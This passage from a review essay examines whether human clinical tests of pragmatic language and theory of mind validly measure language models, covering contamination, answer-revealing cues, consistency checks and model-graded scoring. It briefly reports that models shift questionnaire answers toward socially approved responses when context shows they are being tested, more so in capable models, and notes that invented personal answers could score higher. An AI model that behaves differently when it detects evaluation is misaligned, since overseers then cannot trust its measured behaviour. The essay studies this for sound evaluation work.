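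The APACS Interview includes questions about family and home. A model can truthfully reply that it has neither, which leaves little conversation to score, or it can invent a family and talk fluently about it. The invented answer would probably score higher, even though it breaks Grice's maxim of quality.

There is some direct evidence that human incentives do not transfer to models. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the test-taker decides whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar and then bets one or two sweets on each decision. People want the sweets, so the size of their bet is a sign of their confidence. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, classified 87 percent of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at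 least 90 percent of the time, whichever amount it stood for.

This need not mean that something is missing inside the model. In a quiz in the same study, the models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's did, but the probabilities the models gave to the answer options did so about as well as people's ratings.

Models can fail to cooperate with a test in other ways. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), major models in earlier research refused nearly 30 percent of the items on standard human scales. Other researchers found that models shift their answers towards the socially approved end as a questionnaire goes on, apparently because the context reveals that they are being tested, and that more capable models do this more. People also try to look good on questionnaires,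 but they rarely refuse so many items.

All this evidence concerns bets, ratings and self-descriptions. There is no evidence yet that a lack of human aims also spoils tests of understanding, and the argument that it does is weaker, because choosing what Nina means by "My glass is empty" does not require wanting anything from her.

### What a pass is worth

A clinical cut-off is useful because many people with known difficulties score below it. There is no comparable natural group of models with a known pragmatic disorder. Researchers can create one by damaging models on purpose, as Roll and colleagues did to collect examples of disordered text. They caution that the resulting errors may resemble those of patients without having the same cause.

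A model that scores above the cut-off has done better than the weakest 5 percent of healthy people. This is reassuring about a patient, whose friends can rephrase the occasional idiom he misses, but it is a low standard for a chatbot, which will tend to misread the same idiom for everyone who uses it. Hou and colleagues' results show how little a minimum standard can guarantee. Thirty-two of their models did better than chance on the two-back task, but 19 of these had a balanced accuracy below 60 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent.

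Roll and colleagues plan harder items for their test to reduce ceiling effects, and they have not yet analysed how difficult each item is for models.

### Adapt the tests or replace them?

There are good reasons to keep using human tests. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *Machine Psychology* (2023) that psychology experiments can reveal patterns in a model's behaviour that performance benchmarks miss. Clinical batteries also give every model the same tasks under the same rules, provide human scores for comparison, and classify each wrong answer as a known type. The notes that Sicilia and colleagues' clinician made on InstructGPT's mistakes are more useful to a developer than the model's total score.

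Haznitrama and colleagues show how to defend an adapted test. They divide working memory into keeping information and using it. A model that can see its earlier moves doesn't have to keep them in memory, so they claim to measure only the use of information. A test of hints could likewise claim to measure only inference from words and context, not hearing or memory. Defenders of adapted tests can also point out that tests fail to transfer between groups of people. When Petit and colleagues translated APACS into French, they kept the test and collected new norms.

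Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving models human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. They add that even if test items behaved alike in people and models, the ability might not be the same, because psychologists derived their theories from human bodies and social life. They would rather look for the ways models differ from one another and build tests around those.

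The comparison with a heart monitor suits personality questionnaires better than pragmatic tests, which are more like thermometers. A thermometer can measure the temperature of a robot arm as well as a person's, although 37 degrees is a sign of health only in the person. Similarly, we can check whether an assistant correctly records Barb's "I have to work" as a no without any theory of the assistant's mind. The accuracy score may carry over to models even though the diagnosis and the cut-off don't. Roll and colleagues take a similar position in practice, since they kept the parts of a clinical test that work in writing and dropped any claim to diagnose.

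### Three uses of a score

How much of this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the score.

**Comparing models** is the least demanding use of test scores. It needs no human norms, and Sühr and colleagues accept it. They cite a finding from image recognition that when researchers rebuilt two standard test sets, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. However, such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which commercial language models are not. Changing the answer format can reverse a ranking, as the matrices task shows. A ranking also depends on the mix of items. MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average favours a model that is good at law. Anyone who ranks models on a pragmatic battery should try more than one format and report the margin of error, because a difference of one or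 two points on a 15-item task means little.

**Predicting behaviour with users** requires evidence from outside the test. For this purpose, a model's ability need not be the same as a person's, as long as models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in real conversations. Decades of experience support step 4 of the clinician's argument for people, but the same step can fail badly for models. Researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam. Lawyers who pass it seldom make up court cases, but a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented.

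*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The scores were moderately reliable when the items and prompts varied but, according to Sühr and colleagues' summary, did not match the models' behaviour. Pragmatic tests may do better, since missing a hint on a test is more like missing one in a chat than answering a questionnaire is like making a decision. Nobody seems to have checked this by counting how often each model misses users' hints in real conversations and comparing the counts with its test scores. Only 31 percent of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed made any comparison with a more realistic setting.

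Attributing an ability requires every link in the argument to hold. Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, then needed decades of experiments to establish that the two are separate but connected. Research on models has some advantages. An experimenter can change a model's training data or context and see whether the score moves as the theory predicts, and there is no practice effect because each run starts fresh.

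*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the hope that many imperfect benchmarks together will give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors should average out. This works for errors that differ between benchmarks. But if the literal answer is always wrong on ten tests, they all share the same flaw, and averaging their scores won't remove it.

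## Could a model pass without understanding the speaker?

A model that says Patsy wants John to carry her suitcases may have worked this out from the scene, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data. The presence of a test's questions or answers in training data is called item exposure. It is possible here because the Hinting Task dates from 1995, and research articles print Patsy's remark next to the answers that earn full marks. A model can also do well on a scene that was not in its training data by applying a rule that suits test stories, such as treating every complaint as a request.

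### Has the model met the questions before?

Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers usually judge whether a model has seen a test by how much of it the model can recite. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four published questionnaires about personality, values and morality. They hid the most informative word in each statement, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. The models supplied 39 percent of the hidden words on average, and GPT-5 supplied 79 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5 to aim for a particular score, it missed by an average of 0.1 points on scales of five or six points.

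Some of this is weak evidence of exposure. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "reserved" counts against it, without having seen the questionnaire. Han and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce items from only the questionnaire's name and the item number. The average attempt was about as close to the original as a short definition of the trait would have been. GPT-5's attempts came much closer, so the largest models have probably memorized some of the items. The study covered no pragmatic tests, but large models have very likely seen the Hinting Task or the Strange Stories in training.

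Another method is to reword the questions, since a model that has memorised an answer should do worse when the wording changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports results for six models on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. Most lost accuracy as the wording moved away from the training text, and the average loss in law and ethics was about 20 percentage points. A more roundabout question may also be harder to follow, so memorisation may not explain the whole loss.

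Pragmatic tests are harder to reword because the wording is part of the question. If Patsy says "I need help with these suitcases" instead, the hint disappears. Researchers can change the story around the remark or write new items on the same pattern. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items, and the GPT models did no worse on them than on the published ones. Lombardi and Lenci (2025) wrote all 708 items in the implicature dataset for *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* by hand to keep the overlap with training text small.

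New items rule out recitation, but a model may still have seen the same type of test in training. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose makers deliberately planted published test questions in the training text of some. One of the tests concerns sentences that leave words out, such as "Anna ordered soup and Ben did too." Models trained without the planted questions scored close to zero on it. Models trained with them scored above 50 percent even on questions the researchers had held back, so they had apparently learned how the test works. Training on many hint stories with their answers could likewise raise a model's score on a new hint story.

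Another of the planted tests in *Hubble* uses pairs of nearly identical sentences with different right answers, like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Models that had memorised one sentence of a pair did no better on the other. Changing a test item slightly so that its right answer reverses should therefore catch a model that is only remembering.

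### Changing one detail

Researchers have made such changes most often to the false-belief task, a standard test of theory of mind in children. In one version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what the character thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks of this kind. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, altered the tasks so that the character was no longer mistaken, for instance by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but wrongly gave the same answers to the altered versions.

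GPT-3.5 is out of date, but more recent work found a milder form of the problem. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 downloadable models a balanced set of 192 variants. Larger models generally did better. Phrases such as "X thinks" helped the models when the character was mistaken and hurt them when the character was right. One plausible reason is that people mostly write "she thinks the keys are in the drawer" when the keys may be somewhere else, so a model can learn to associate "thinks" with error.

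The closest equivalent among pragmatic tests is Arai and Ren's set of questions whose meaning changes with the situation. The best model of 2025 answered about two thirds of the hard items correctly. That is more than it could get by always reading a question the same way, but it still follows the situation less reliably than people do.

### Cues that give the answer away

Suppose a test of irony has 40 short stories, half of them ironic. Eighteen of the ironic stories end with a compliment, and so do two of the sincere ones. A program that answers "ironic" whenever a story ends with a compliment gets 36 of the 40 right without using anything else in the story.

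Test writers can measure such a cue before giving the test to any model by using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With half the stories ironic, the uncertainty about the right answer is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a compliment reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the compliment provides about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. In a well-balanced test it would provide none. Strachan and colleagues' irony test controls for this by using the same remark in a sincere and an ironic version of each story.

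*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) uses a score of this kind to check theory-of-mind datasets for links between the right answer and features such as its length or the number of words it shares with the story. The researchers also asked an advanced model to look for rules that would reveal the answers, and such models found about 80 percent of the simple rules. On some tasks, a program could score up to 99 percent by exploiting accidental patterns.

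A test can also reveal reliance on cues by changing a cue without changing the right answer. *PragMatch* (2026) does this for models that interpret pictures with captions. It removes cues such as hashtags or the word "ironic" from sarcastic posts and adds them to posts that are not sarcastic. A model that has grasped the sarcasm should give the same answers as before. This check complements Ullman's, which changes a detail that reverses the answer and so detects models that ignore the details of a story. *PragMatch* detects models that react to irrelevant details.

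Researchers disagree about whether more training solves the problem. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for right answers, produced skills that carried over to other tasks and held up when those tasks were changed. Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, trained small models on false-belief tasks and concluded that the models had probably learned only the narrow task, not a general ability. The results may differ because of the models and datasets, so a high score after such training needs checking on different kinds of tasks.

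### A window with a broken handle

According to Grice, a hearer relies on what the speaker believes. Someone who asks "Can you open the window?" without knowing that the handle is broken is making a request. If she knows about the handle, and the hearer knows that she knows, she may really be asking whether the window still opens. Agnese Lombardi and Alessandro Lenci of the University of Pisa have built several experiments on this idea, in which they keep the remark the same and change what the people in the story know.

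Lenci presented an early version in *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs* (2024). It covered indirect requests, suggestions, refusals, threats, sarcasm, exaggeration and rhetorical questions, and tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, along with 360 people in groups of 30. The models also answered each question with no story, and with a neutral story that gave no information about anyone's beliefs. If a model interprets a remark as a request in all three cases, the beliefs in the story did not produce that interpretation. Lombardi and Lenci (2025) concluded in *What Do You Mean?* that models sometimes work out what a speaker intends, but not by reasoning about beliefs.

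*Doing Things with Words* (2025) went further and had the model act. It used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations like a role-playing game. Each character has its own memory, and a "Game Master" works out the consequences of what the characters do. The listener hears the remark and chooses one of four actions. The study ran 200 simulations, 40 for each of five tasks.

| Task | Speaker knows about the handle | Listener knows about it | Listener knows what the speaker knows | Expected response |
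|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Takes it as a request and says the window can't open |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Takes it as a request and tries to open the window |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Says the window can't open |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | As in task 1 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Takes it as a real question about the window |

The model rarely chose the expected action. Its accuracy followed no clear pattern across the tasks, and telling the listener what the speaker knew made no significant difference. In a second stage, the model described the effects of each action and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well those effects fitted the scene. Its average ratings never exceeded 2.11. Lombardi and Lenci take these results as support for the view that models exploit statistical patterns instead of reasoning about beliefs.

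The simulation went badly, but the results are weaker evidence about theory of mind. In tasks 1 and 3, "No, the handle is broken" is a sensible reply to both the request and the literal question, so the listener can choose the right action without deciding which one the speaker meant. In task 2, the listener only has to act on its own beliefs. A model that fails these tasks is not using its own character's knowledge, which is a different fault from misjudging the speaker's. Lombardi and Lenci found that information about the scene sometimes disappeared when the program summarised one step for the next, which is one possible cause. Each character also had a randomly chosen personality, and a disagreeable listener might choose to leave a window shut.

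The simulations, run in November 2024, used GPT-4o-mini, which was a small and cheap model even then, although the paper's abstract calls it GPT-4. The paper gives no human scores for the same simulations. Task 5 is the most interesting because the right action does depend on what the speaker knows. It would be worth repeating with people and with a current model.

### Does taking a hint require theory of mind?

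Whether a model could pass without understanding the speaker depends partly on the hint. Lenci notes that a hearer can understand a conventional request such as "Could you pass me the salt?" without thinking about anyone's mind. But the meaning of "It's cold in here", said by a passenger in a car, depends on what the passenger knows. It is probably a complaint if the passenger knows that the heater is broken, and otherwise it may be a request to turn the heater on. Wagner, Alon and colleagues argue in *Mind Your Theory* that theory of mind involves two steps. The hearer first decides whether, and how deeply, to think about the other person's mind, and then makes the inference. Most tests of models cover only the inference. The models that read an apology into a parent's sheepish request to turn down the music may have failed at the first step, by reasoning more deeply about the parent's mind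 than the scene called for.

*Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2026) uses 708 items to separate pragmatics from theory of mind. Some items seem to need only knowledge of how people talk. "John and Jerry bought a piano" suggests that they bought it together, whoever says it. Others seem to require guessing the speaker's intentions, as when someone answers "What happened to the roast beef?" with "The dog is looking very happy." If models do well on the first type and badly on the second, they can have the first ability without the second. Lombardi and Lenci add that the Strange Stories mix the two abilities, so a high score on them doesn't show which one a model has.

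Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *ToM in LLM is not ToM, but a Pragmatic Effect*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on pragmatic examples. Its scores on theory-of-mind tests rose substantially, although the examples included no explicit lessons about beliefs. As their title indicates, they interpret this as the model passing theory-of-mind tests by being good with language. But the scores could also have risen because the examples taught the model something about minds.

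Tsvilodub and colleagues, who favour the idea of a shared ability, also examined the activity inside their models. They adapted a method from brain research that compares a person's brain activity during stories that involve a false belief with activity during similar stories that don't. The model version records each unit's activity for both kinds of story and picks out the units that differ most. Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence that such units support theory of mind, and they call their evidence that pragmatic reasoning uses the same mechanisms "suggestive". This kind of evidence could in principle show which of the two interpretations of the training result is right, which test scores alone can't do.

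### Is there a consistent theory behind the answers?

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's answers about people are consistent. If a model has a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, it should apply the same theory in different settings, and its predictions should agree with its explanations.

In the first setting, a character called Jason is in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes or dislikes each fruit. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes. The sensible prediction is the box, unless Jason thinks that it holds only a fruit he dislikes and that the basket has something better.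 GPT-4o's answers agreed best with rules that combined beliefs, desires and effort in this way. They agreed less well with a rule that always chose the box, although the box is the right prediction 85 percent of the time.

The second setting is a film festival with the same logic. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Every situation in the room has a counterpart at the festival, so the researchers expected the answers to match almost perfectly.

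| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes, given what he did and likes | 0.78 |
| What he likes, given what he did and believes | 0.18 |
| Both his beliefs and his tastes, given what he did | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over reasonably well between the two settings. The paper reports no human answers to either setting, so it is unknown how well people's inferences would carry over. The settings are also equivalent only to someone who thinks the walk and the wait would deter Jason equally, and a person might expect him to walk 50 steps for a favourite fruit but not to wait an extra 85 minutes for a favourite type of film.

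The third study avoids this objection because it stays within one setting. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that people who dislike apples will walk past a box of apples. Then when it learns that someone walked past such a box, it should find it more likely that he dislikes apples. Probability theory gives the exact relation:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

The left side is how likely the mental state is given the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Muchovej and colleagues calculated what GPT-4o should have inferred from its own predictions and compared that with what it actually inferred. In a more lenient check, they fed each inferred belief or desire back to the model to see whether it now predicted the action it had just explained. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings.

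This is better evidence than a low score on a human test, because GPT-4o failed by its own standard. But the study tested one model, from May 2024, and the researchers took its answers from the probabilities it gave to the next word, so it could not reason first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, but current models may not, because they usually reason before they answer and could check a prediction against an explanation.

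### Knowing what someone will do, and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they only test whether a model can predict what others will do. When a person predicts well, the result is informative because we expect them to use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues call predicting others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and adapting to it functional theory of mind.

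One example is rock, paper, scissors over 100 rounds against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who notices the pattern can win nearly every round. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the best possible score and the actual one. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
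|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2, same size, chat version | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The largest Llama 2 model could say what its opponent would do almost every time, but it played little better than at random. These models date from 2023, and the newest systems would be unlikely to lose to someone who always plays rock, but the gap between knowing and doing remains. In Bila and colleagues' block-building game, GPT-5.1 lost the most confidence in Lisa's incomplete instructions and still asked her no questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, treats this gap as a current criticism of theory-of-mind tests. A test of hints has the same weakness if it only asks what Nina means by "My glass is empty", because an assistant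 that answers correctly might still not bring her a drink.

### Similar ratings, different patterns

A model could also agree with people about each sentence and still organise the sentences differently. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm, jokes and slang. Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

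The researchers compared the models' ratings with people's in two ways. For surface similarity, they averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the averages. For representational similarity, they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as coordinates and measured the distance between every pair of sentences. If people's ratings place "bite the bullet" near "that's the last straw" and far from "the dog is outside", the ratings of a model that represents language similarly should do the same. The table gives the models' correlations with people when the instructions asked for a rating and a one-sentence reason.

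| Model | Surface similarity | Representational similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues found that two halves of their human sample agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with people, and that the gap was widest for idioms and slang. They conclude that similar answers can come from different underlying representations of language.

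The word "representations" is misleading. The distances are calculated from the ratings, so both columns describe behaviour, and neither shows what goes on inside a model. Averaging also smooths out random differences between sentences, which tends to make the first column higher. The study does show that agreement on averages can hide disagreement about particular sentences. It found no steady improvement from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, which the researchers present as evidence that size doesn't matter. But the last two models are almost the same size (27 and 31 billion parameters), and all three come from different generations. The sentences also appeared without context, so the ratings provide little evidence about how a model uses a situation to work out what someone means.

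### Three views of what competence is

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) traces much of the disagreement about models to the question of whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computations that produce it. The same question divides opinion on pragmatic competence.

One view is that competence is reliable behaviour across contexts. An assistant that takes hints when there are hints, takes plain remarks plainly and adjusts to each speaker is competent, however it does this. Riemer and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing that it makes no practical difference whether a system contains an explicit model of other minds, as long as it adapts to people. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) offers some evidence that models are competent in this sense. It tests 22 models on pairs of equally plausible remarks that imply different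 things, asking what the speaker means and when someone would choose one remark over the other. Even models without any training in following instructions were sensitive to the difference, and further training improved them. The failures with Lisa's instructions, changing situations and Indian customs are evidence against such competence, but they are failures of behaviour, so better models could overcome them.

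A second view, closer to Grice, is that competence requires representing the speaker's intentions. For Grice, a speaker who means something intends the hearer to believe it, and to do so partly by recognising that intention. A hearer who reaches the right answer from the word "nuisance" has not understood Patsy in this sense. Muchovej and colleagues' consistency checks bear directly on this kind of competence, and they count against GPT-4o. Lombardi and Lenci's studies of belief are weaker evidence that models lack it, and Tsvilodub and colleagues' work on shared units is some evidence that they have it. High scores on clinical tests hardly bear on the question, since a hearer can get them in several ways.

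The philosopher Vít Gvoždiak argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2026) that pragmatic concepts need revising. He says most research on models applies theories that philosophers developed for people and uses human behaviour as a fixed standard. He objects to what he calls substitutionalism, in which researchers let one model stand for AI in general and one language for all languages, or put models in the place of human speakers while ignoring how people change the way they talk to machines. He also describes "context frustration", in which models can process ever longer texts but share less and less of a situation with the person writing to them.

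Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic theories of interpretation, in particular the Rational Speech Act framework. In a simple example of how it works, someone says "Some athletes smoke", and either some but not all athletes smoke or all of them do.

1. Taken literally, "some" fits both possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/2. "All" fits only the second, which then has a probability of 1.
2. A speaker who wants to be informative chooses words in proportion to how well they would lead a literal hearer to the truth. If all athletes smoke, she says "all" with a probability of 2/3 and "some" with a probability of 1/3. If only some do, she has to say "some".
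3. A hearer who knows this and hears "some" compares 1 with 1/3, and concludes that "not all" has a probability of 3/4.

The framework expresses Grice's reasoning about a cooperative speaker as calculations, and it allows for degrees of confidence, which suits a language model. It may still depend on an account of the speaker's mind, because step 2 is a theory of what she wants and how she chooses her words.

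There is less evidence for this view than for the other two, and much of it is indirect. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs* (2026), Lombardi and Lenci point out that people's interpretations of implicatures vary a good deal, so a test with one right answer misrepresents people as well as models. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* argues that researchers should study people and AI systems while they interact, instead of giving AI systems tests made for individual people. Hota and Jokinen's experiment moves toward this by having people rate chatbots' replies to indirect messages. Evidence that people hint differently to a chatbot than to a friend would be stronger, because a test full of remarks between friends would then measure the wrong skill for a chatbot.

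### Don't we judge patients by their behaviour too?

Someone who thinks models deserve their scores can reply that clinicians never observe understanding directly either. When a patient explains what Patsy wants, the clinician infers from his words that he has understood her. If his words are enough evidence, it seems unfair to require more from a model.

The reply is right that behaviour can be evidence of understanding, so we shouldn't dismiss every score just because the test-taker is a program. But the same answer is better evidence of understanding when it comes from a patient than from a model, because the clinician already knows a lot about him. He is unlikely to have read the scoring guide. He probably couldn't pass just by spotting compliments, since few people have seen the thousands of examples needed to learn to do that. People also mostly use what they know about others when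 they deal with them, so the clinician can expect a patient who explains hints to act on them at least some of the time. None of this is certain, which is why clinicians also ask the family. As Lenci remarks, people also often get by on familiar phrases without thinking about the speaker.

For a model, a researcher has to replace this background knowledge with further tests. Altered stories can show whether the model is reciting, and balanced sets of items can show whether it relies on cues. Tasks that require an action can show whether it uses what it predicts, and consistency checks can show whether its answers about people fit together. These tests still look only at behaviour, so the reply holds in a modified form, in which behaviour can be enough but a model has to show more of it than a patient does.

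Some followers of Grice would still not say that a model understands the speaker, even if it passed all these tests. They would need evidence about what happens inside the model, of the kind that Tsvilodub and colleagues are starting to collect. They would also have to explain why they ask for more than Grice did, since he left open how a hearer actually arrives at an implicature.

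## How should a pragmatic test for models be built and scored?

Two projects from November 2025 worked on parts of this problem. Roll and colleagues adapted a clinical aphasia test so that a language model can take it. Boldi and colleagues had a model score people's answers to ABaCo. Neither group tested a model's pragmatic competence, but anyone building such a test will face the same choices about what to keep from the clinical test, who scores the answers and how far to trust the scores.

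### A clinical test in writing

The Quick Aphasia Battery has eight subtests and takes a clinician 15 to 20 minutes. Roll and colleagues worked with speech-language pathologists to reduce it to the Text Aphasia Battery (TAB), which has four subtests of five items each.

| Subtest | What the model does | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Text | Writes three to five sentences on a topic | "Tell me about your first job" | 19 features, each present or absent |
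| Word Comprehension | Picks one of six words | Which is worn on the feet: boot, boat, lion, drum, violin or giraffe? | Right or wrong |
| Sentence Comprehension | Answers yes or no | "Do you cut the grass with an axe?" | Right or wrong |
| Repetition | Copies a word or sentence | "catastrophe" | Exact match |

Roll and colleagues left out tasks that need a voice, a hand or a picture, such as naming objects and repeating words aloud. For Connected Text, they started with a 27-item scheme for rating recorded speech and dropped eight items, including pauses, slow speech and poor articulation. The remaining 19 include trouble finding a word, invented words, needless repetition, and sentences that convey almost nothing.

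Roll and colleagues also restated what a task measures when converting it to text changed this. Repeating a sentence tests whether a patient can hold sounds in mind, but they say it tests whether a model can copy a text without paraphrasing or adding to it. Anyone who adapts a clinical task should do the same for each subtest.

The Connected Text topics work less well. A model has never had a first job, but Roll and colleagues wrote instructions to stop it from saying so because they needed several sentences of ordinary prose to examine. That is reasonable when looking for aphasia-like errors, but on a pragmatic test it would reward invention over truth. The APACS Interview's questions about family and home would have the same problem.

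TAB does not directly test pragmatics. Fifteen of its 20 items concern word meanings, sentence structure or copying, and none requires working out an implied meaning. Its closest measure of pragmatics is a mark for off-topic remarks.

A simple program can score three of the subtests. Roll and colleagues scored Connected Text with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving it a definition and an example of each feature and two scored transcripts. To check its marks, they had five speech-language pathologists rate 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from models the researchers had deliberately damaged. Of these texts, 82 had two or three raters.

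Roll and colleagues measured agreement on these 82 texts with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa depends heavily on how one combines the 19 features.

| Method of combining the features | Pathologists with each other | Gemini with the pathologists' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by how often each feature occurred | 0.286 | 0.255 |
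| Without features that never occurred | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| Simple average | 0.061 | 0.794 |

They prefer the weighted figures and conclude that Gemini is about as reliable as the experts. They are right to reject the simple average, which gives Gemini full credit for never reporting features that never occurred. But leaving those features out also solves that problem, and it puts Gemini well ahead of the experts. The columns also aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote is usually more stable than one person's opinion and so easier to agree with.

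The low agreement between the pathologists matters more than the comparison with Gemini, because a model that matches experts who often disagree about whether a feature is present has not achieved much. Raters agreed far more on APACS Brief. Bischetti and colleagues gave them a manual with example answers from pilot sessions, and a second rater's total scores for 80 people agreed almost perfectly with the first rater's (0.97, where 1 is perfect). Totals are easier to agree on than single features, so this comparison overstates the difference. Even so, a test's designers should write such a manual and check that people using it agree before they let a model do any marking.

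### When a model does the marking

Boldi and colleagues took the ABaCo answers of ten healthy older adults (average age about 70) and kept the items that make sense in writing. GPT-4o marked each answer 0 or 1 using the clinical rules. After excluding unreadable or missing marks, the researchers had 2,025 to compare with the experts' marks.

| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
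| **Expert: correct** | 1,669 | 111 | 1,780 |
| **Expert: wrong** | 109 | 136 | 245 |
| **Total** | 1,778 | 247 | 2,025 |

GPT-4o and the experts agreed on 1,805 marks, or 89.1 percent, which sounds excellent. But the kappa was only 0.491, because healthy people get most of the items right and both raters marked about 88 percent of the answers correct. Suppose that both had marked answers at random while keeping those proportions. They would have agreed on "correct" 77.2 percent of the time (0.879 × 0.878) and on "wrong" 1.5 percent of the time (0.121 × 0.122), for a total of 78.7 percent. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

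κ = (0.8914 − 0.7866) / (1 − 0.7866) = 0.491

Marking every answer correct would have matched the experts' marks 87.9 percent of the time. The point of marking is to find errors, and GPT-4o found 136 of the 245 wrong answers, or 56 percent.

It was too lenient in all 18 of its errors on commands. For example, it accepted "Stop asking questions, please", which the expert had rejected. Its mark is defensible, since the sentence is an imperative. It was too strict in 58 of its 75 errors on deceit. For example, one person suggested an evasive reply for Luca, the boy hiding his skateboard, and it gave no point for the reply, though the expert had accepted it.

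Boldi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o misjudged commands because a transcript lacks the tone of voice that separates an order from a request. They think its strictness about deceit may come from training that makes a model reluctant to say someone is being dishonest. Deceit and irony together account for 61 percent of the disagreements, so GPT-4o struggled most where a rater has to judge a speaker's intent.

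The study used one prompt and marked each answer once. When a peer reviewer asked what level of kappa would be acceptable in a clinic, Boldi and colleagues did not give one, and replied that they recommend GPT-4o only as a supervised second rater. A newer model would probably do better, but measuring by how much requires comparing its marks with experts' marks.

### What a weak judge does to a comparison

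Researchers often use one model to grade the written answers of others. For a pragmatic test the temptation is strong, because explained answers are the most informative kind and the most expensive to mark. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that a judge that makes mistakes shrinks the difference between two models by a constant factor:

measured gap = true gap × (share of right answers it accepts + share of wrong answers it catches − 1)

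With GPT-4o's results on ABaCo, the factor is 0.938 + 0.555 − 1, or 0.49. If two models' explanations were right 90 and 95 percent of the time, this judge would score them at 88.8 and 91.3 percent.

The judge's errors also distort individual scores. GPT-4o marked 87.8 percent of the ten people's answers correct, against the experts' 87.9 percent, but only because the 111 right answers it marked wrong happened to offset the 109 wrong answers it marked right. The errors would not cancel at other levels of ability. For example, if a model gave the right explanation 60 percent of the time, the same error rates would give it a score of 74 percent.

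Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for this. People mark a sample of the answers, the researchers use the sample to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction, and they then calculate:

corrected score = (reported score + share of wrong answers caught − 1) / (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers caught − 1)

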